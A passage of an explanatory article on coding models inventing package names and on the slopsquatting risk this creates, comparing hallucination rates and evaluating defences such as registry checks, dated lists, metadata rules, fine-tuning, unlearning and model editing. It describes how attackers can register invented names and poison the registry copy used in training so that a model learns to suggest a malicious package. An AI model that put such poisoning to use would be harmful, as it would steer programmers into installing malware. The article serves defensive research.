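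The best commercial models seem to have improved little. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model of 2024, has a recalculated rate of 3.76% for Python and JavaScript combined, close to Claude Haiku 4.5's 3.63%. Churilov also concludes that the best new model is about level with GPT-4 Turbo, but he compares his results with the 3.59% that Spracklen's team reported, which is GPT-4 Turbo's rate for Python alone. All five newer models did worse than that in Python, at 4.38% or more, but better than GPT-4 Turbo in JavaScript, at 2.93% or less against 4.00%.

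Even these comparisons are approximate. GPT-4 Turbo named about four packages per Python sample because the researchers asked it for lists, while Claude Haiku 4.5 named fewer than one per response. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make their hallucination rates misleadingly low.

Churilov and *Importing Phantoms* both measure hallucination as a share of responses, and his rates of 2.15% to 3.39% are far below the earlier study's average of 20.87%. The difference is probably due partly to newer models and partly to the tasks, since Churilov's were mostly about popular topics and packages, while several of the 13 in *Importing Phantoms* were obscure. The best of the three 70-billion-parameter Llama models in the earlier study had a rate of 1.76%, lower than any of Churilov's five models.

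The gap has not closed for small open models. The eight that Djire and colleagues tested in 2026 invented between 16.1% and 47.9% of the packages they named. Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results show what people still using them can expect, not how well a new small model would do. One of the eight, Llama 3.1 8B, invented 29.7% of the packages it mentioned, while *Importing Phantoms* found invented packages in 15.24% of its responses. The model was the same, but Djire's team asked it for lists of packages, and it named about 12 in a typical Python or JavaScript answer, including many that did not exist.

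## Which defences work against invented package names

*Importing Phantoms* proposes four defences: checking every suggested name against a dated package list, preferring familiar packages, naming the wanted package in the prompt, and using coding benchmark scores to help choose a model. Krishna and colleagues did not test whether any of these reduces the problem.

Preferring familiar packages is a sensible defence, but it is hard to apply when people don't know which packages suit a task, which is often why they ask a model for help. Download counts are a poor substitute for familiarity, since Lanyado's empty huggingface-cli package received thousands of downloads.

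Naming the package works because models tend to use whatever package the prompt names. For the same reason, a wrong name in the prompt is dangerous. When Hillah and colleagues asked six models for code that used a little-known library called pyzenith, all six imported it. Users who follow this advice therefore have to check the name themselves instead of relying on the model to do it.

A model's score on the HumanEval coding benchmark is a weak guide to how often it invents packages, although models with higher scores tend to do so less. Llama 3.1 70B solved 80.5% of the HumanEval problems and the 8B version solved 72.6%, but the 70B version invented packages more often. GPT-4o had the highest score, 92.1%, and invented a package in 5.42% of responses.

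### One invented name, two checks

An existence check asks the live registry whether a name is registered before anyone installs it. A dated package list contains only the packages that existed before the model's knowledge cutoff. Take again the model whose training data ends in December 2023 and which suggests securehashlib. The result of each check depends on who has registered the name, and when:

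| Who registered securehashlib | Live existence check | Dated list |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Flags it | Flags it |
| An attacker, in June 2024 | Passes it | Flags it |
| An attacker, in June 2023 | Passes it | Passes it |
| An honest developer, in June 2024 | Passes it | Flags it |

The live check flags a name only while installing it would fail anyway. The check is still useful because the programmer can remove the name from the code before an attacker registers it.

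The dated list flags a name that an attacker registers after the cutoff. It relies on the study's assumption that a model can learn package names only from its training data. That assumption fails when an assistant searches the web, reads current documentation or gets the name from the user. In those cases the model may correctly suggest a package newer than its training data, and the list will flag it.

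These false alarms become more likely as a model ages. The study's PyPI list of January 2025 had 604,814 names, and Churilov puts the total in July 2026 at about 857,000. A list frozen at the first date would lack about 29% of the registry 18 months later. For npm, which grew from 3.39 million names to about 4.2 million, the share is about 19%. Such a list would probably wrongly flag a much smaller share of suggestions, because programmers mostly use established packages.

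Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that the list does not deal with malicious packages that were in the registry before the cutoff, and they leave those to the registries.

### What an existence check misses

Some names that models suggest belong to real packages that do something else. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four such names (tabula, haystack, pil and faiss) on PyPI on 2 September 2026, and all four existed. The tabula package formats text tables and had its last release in 2012, while a programmer who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs tabula-py. The haystack package searches a computer's memory for data structures, while haystack-ai is a toolkit for building applications with language models. All four packages are years old, so a dated list for a current model would pass them too.

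Schipper took the names from Raj and Sahu's August 2026 study of local models. Their system first checks whether PyPI has a package under a given name and, if not, marks the name as invented. If the package exists, a classifier examines its name and metadata, such as the number of maintainers and whether it links to a GitHub repository. The PyPI check alone would have missed half of their 179 flagged names, because those were already on PyPI.

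That half overstates the share of invented names that an existence check misses, because it includes the 54 flags for correct import names such as `pil`. Without them, 36 of 125 flags, or 29%, are for registered names. Raj and Sahu did not inspect each of those packages to see whether it was harmful. The 54 flags still have some use, because a programmer whose program fails at `import tabula` may run `pip install tabula` and get the wrong package.

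Existence checks also flag correct code, such as a JavaScript program that imports `@ember/service`, a part of Ember's main package with no npm entry of its own. Schipper found another case in his records from August 2026, when his coding agents proposed 121 install commands with 34 different package names. The only name missing from the registries belonged to a tool he had written himself and never published.

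His first script for collecting the names also picked up three ordinary words, "installation", "both" and "binaries", and the registries had an entry for each. A word that was never meant as a package name can therefore easily pass the check, though one developer's records are not enough to estimate an error rate.

### Can metadata reveal a suspicious package?

The maintainer count and the GitHub link, two of the ten features in Raj and Sahu's classifier, provide 82% of its signal. A handwritten rule that flags a package if either is missing did as well as the classifier. The rule averaged 0.99 and the classifier 0.98 on F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Neither figure is precise, because each model's test set contained only 2 to 12 invented names.

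An attacker could easily evade the rule by adding a GitHub link to a package page. Raj and Sahu did not test forged metadata, and they expect the classifier to flag legitimate new packages for months after publication. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) also lists high false-positive rates among the shortcomings of earlier defences against packages with misleading names.

Hillah and colleagues deal with this uncertainty by giving each warning a probability. Their detector assigns about 0.98 to a name missing from PyPI and 0.30 to a package registered within the past 180 days with an empty author field. A company could send anything above 0.20 to a person for review and block only anything above 0.90.

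The 0.30 is a starting guess that reviewers' decisions update. After reviewers find *k* such packages legitimate and none malicious, the probability becomes 3/(10 + *k*), so 20 legitimate packages would lower it to 0.10.

In a test on 1,734 pieces of code, the metadata rules added ten warnings to those from the registry lookup. All ten were about two packages, pyzenith and chartcraft, which may both be legitimate young projects. The test shows that metadata rules can flag new packages that pass the registry lookup, but not that they can identify malicious ones.

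Ordinary code-checking tools help only before a programmer installs the invented package. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that examine a program without running it, and they found between 14% and 85% of library hallucinations, a category that also includes invented functions and parameters. These tools can report an import that matches no known library, but if the programmer has already installed an attacker's securehashlib, the import will look valid.

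### Helping or retraining the model

Other defences try to stop the model from producing the name at all. Spracklen and colleagues tested three on two open coding models.

For retrieval, the researchers built a database of statements describing the questions that each of the 20,000 most popular PyPI packages could help answer. Before the model replied, they added to the prompt the five statements closest to the request. For self-refinement, they asked the model whether the packages it had named were valid and, if it said no, made it answer again without them, up to five times. For fine-tuning, they trained the models further on 560,000 earlier responses from which they had removed the invented names.

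| Model | No defence | Retrieval | Self-refinement | Fine-tuning | All three together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.14% | 12.24% | 13.04% | 2.66% | 2.40% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.28% | 13.40% | 25.51% | 10.27% | 9.32% |

The rates are the share of package mentions that are invented. Self-refinement barely helped CodeLlama, which tended to call every package valid. Retrieval halved CodeLlama's rate without changing the model, but someone has to maintain the database it retrieves from.

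Fine-tuning reduced invention most, but it roughly halved DeepSeek's HumanEval score, from 51.4% to 25.3%, and lowered CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. The DeepSeek result shows a weakness in choosing models by benchmark score, because the fine-tuned version scored lower but invented far fewer packages.

Asking a model for another answer may not fix an error, even when an outside detector has found it. In Raj and Sahu's system, a retry fixed 28 of the 114 responses that needed one. The system then passed 85 of the remaining failures to Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from the same family, which fixed 14. The two models often invented the same names. Raj and Sahu suggest a fallback from another family but did not test one. It would probably not remove every shared error, since all five of Churilov's models invented some of the same names.

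### Unlearning and model editing

Newer methods try to change how a model names packages without damaging its other abilities. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, call theirs adaptive unlearning. The model answers a coding request and lists the packages it needs, and a program looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's index. Training then reduces a total error with three parts:

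total error = 1.00 × *valid* + 1.25 × *invented* + 1.00 × *other*

The *valid* part falls as the model gives registered names a higher probability, and the *invented* part falls as it gives unregistered names a lower one. The *other* part keeps the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before. When a request no longer produces invented names, or after five rounds of training on it, the model rewords the request and the process continues.

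On a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, the share of invented names fell from 21.23% to 2.56%, and the average score on four coding benchmarks rose from 66.98 to 68.57. On a 16-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 27.75% to 6.13%, but the coding average dropped from 77.4 to 73.17.

Both parts of the training matter for the smaller model. When the researchers only reinforced valid names or only suppressed invented ones, the model still invented about 12% of its package names.

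The test was narrow, however. The team trained on 20 requests chosen because they provoke invented names, then tested on 40 rewordings of the same requests. The improvement persisted when the requests were reworded, but this test doesn't show whether it extends to new tasks.

The training also changed more than package names. The team measured how far the 7B model's output probabilities had moved from the original, where 0 means no change. The shift was 1.42 for package recommendations, 0.99 for general instructions and 0.08 for code. The program also checks only that a name is registered, not that the package suits the task. In one example, training made the model recommend wsgiref, which comes with Python and needs no installation.

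Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, make a smaller change with a method called BOUND. It finds the five weight matrices (large tables of parameters) that most affect how likely the model is to produce invented names rather than real ones. It then trains small matrices attached to these five, leaving the original parameters unchanged. Each edit used 50 requests and took under two minutes, including the search for the five matrices. The added data averaged 731 kilobytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for a fully fine-tuned model.

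The researchers tested BOUND on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using requests that had often led each model to invent names. On requests outside the training set, the share of invented names in package recommendations fell by 65.4%, from 44.2% to 15.3%. The share in install commands fell by 34.0%.

In code generation the reduction was only 12.8%, from 26.2% to 22.8%. The measurement may partly explain this, because the researchers used the unedited model to translate import names into package names, and that model could invent names too. Even so, a defence that works well on recommendation lists may not work as well in code.

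Liu and colleagues also show that a low hallucination rate can be misleading. After full fine-tuning on the same 50 requests, Llama 3.1 8B invented no names in install commands, but it produced no valid ones either. BOUND avoided this problem, and HumanEval scores stayed within about two percentage points of the originals.

### When the attacker registers the name first

Training methods that use the registry to decide which names are valid can help an attacker. Suppose someone registers securehashlib before the researchers save their copy of PyPI's index. The lookup then labels the name as valid, and adaptive unlearning makes the model more likely to suggest it. Nothing in the training process reveals the mistake. *LLM Ghostbusters* calls this oracle poisoning, where the oracle is the source that labels names as valid or invented, and recommends checking the saved copy for malicious registrations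 before using it.

Fine-tuning on responses filtered with a registry list has the same weakness. Retrieval from a database of the most popular packages is harder to corrupt, because an attacker's package would have to become popular to enter the database.

A dated list gives partial protection here. BOUND treats a package as valid only if it had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff, so an attacker who registers securehashlib later cannot change its label. The list may be better suited to labelling packages than to checking an assistant's suggestions, because a model without web access has no legitimate source of information about newer packages. An attacker who registered the name before the cutoff would still succeed.

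Poisoning is unlikely to affect many names, since people registered only about 1% of Churilov's invented names in six months. But an attacker needs only one, and a poisoned model might suggest it more often than before.

### What registries can block

PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names and treats some spellings as equivalent, so nobody can register a name that differs from an existing one only in punctuation or capital letters. Its security team told Churilov that these defences left 41 of the names he disclosed in April 2026 open to registration. The team did not say which 41, and his list included some correct import names, so the figure does not measure how well PyPI's rules block invented names.

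When npm removes malware, it can put a harmless placeholder under the name so that nobody else can take it. The models in Churilov's study suggested 13 npm names with a malware history, all of which already had placeholders. These names would pass an existence check, but installing one would not deliver the malware. However, npm normally adds a placeholder only after an attack has begun.

Registries or volunteers can also reserve names in advance. Krishna and colleagues describe a security engineer who registered a harmless placeholder called arangodb on RubyGems, the Ruby package registry, to keep squatters from taking the name. Its description tells anyone who finds it that they failed to check whether ChatGPT's code named a real package. Reserving every invented name is impractical, because Spracklen and colleagues collected 205,474 of them from 16 models. Reserving the 104 names that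 all five of Churilov's models invented would be more manageable.

### What installers and agents can block

An installer or coding agent can refuse any package that is not on an approved list. This would stop securehashlib in every row of the earlier table unless someone had approved it. Spracklen and colleagues consider a curated list more effective than a list of everything in the registry, but they also consider it blunt and say it needs constant updating. It suits a company with a stable set of packages better than a programmer trying out new tools.

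A waiting period makes the installer refuse packages younger than a set age. The delay gives researchers and automated scanners time to find malware, but an attacker can register a name and wait. The delay also holds back legitimate new packages. On the day Hillah and colleagues checked PyPI, chartcraft was 65 days old and pyzenith was 156 days old. A 30-day wait would have allowed both, a 90-day wait only pyzenith, and a 180-day wait neither. No waiting period would have stopped the four old packages that Schipper looked up.

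The remaining option is to have a person approve each package before an agent installs it. Approving every command would soon become tiresome, but approving each new name once might not. Schipper's agents proposed 34 different names in a month, or about one a day. The approval screen needs to show more than that the package exists. A programmer who wanted to read PDF files would see from tabula's description and 2012 release date that it was the wrong package.
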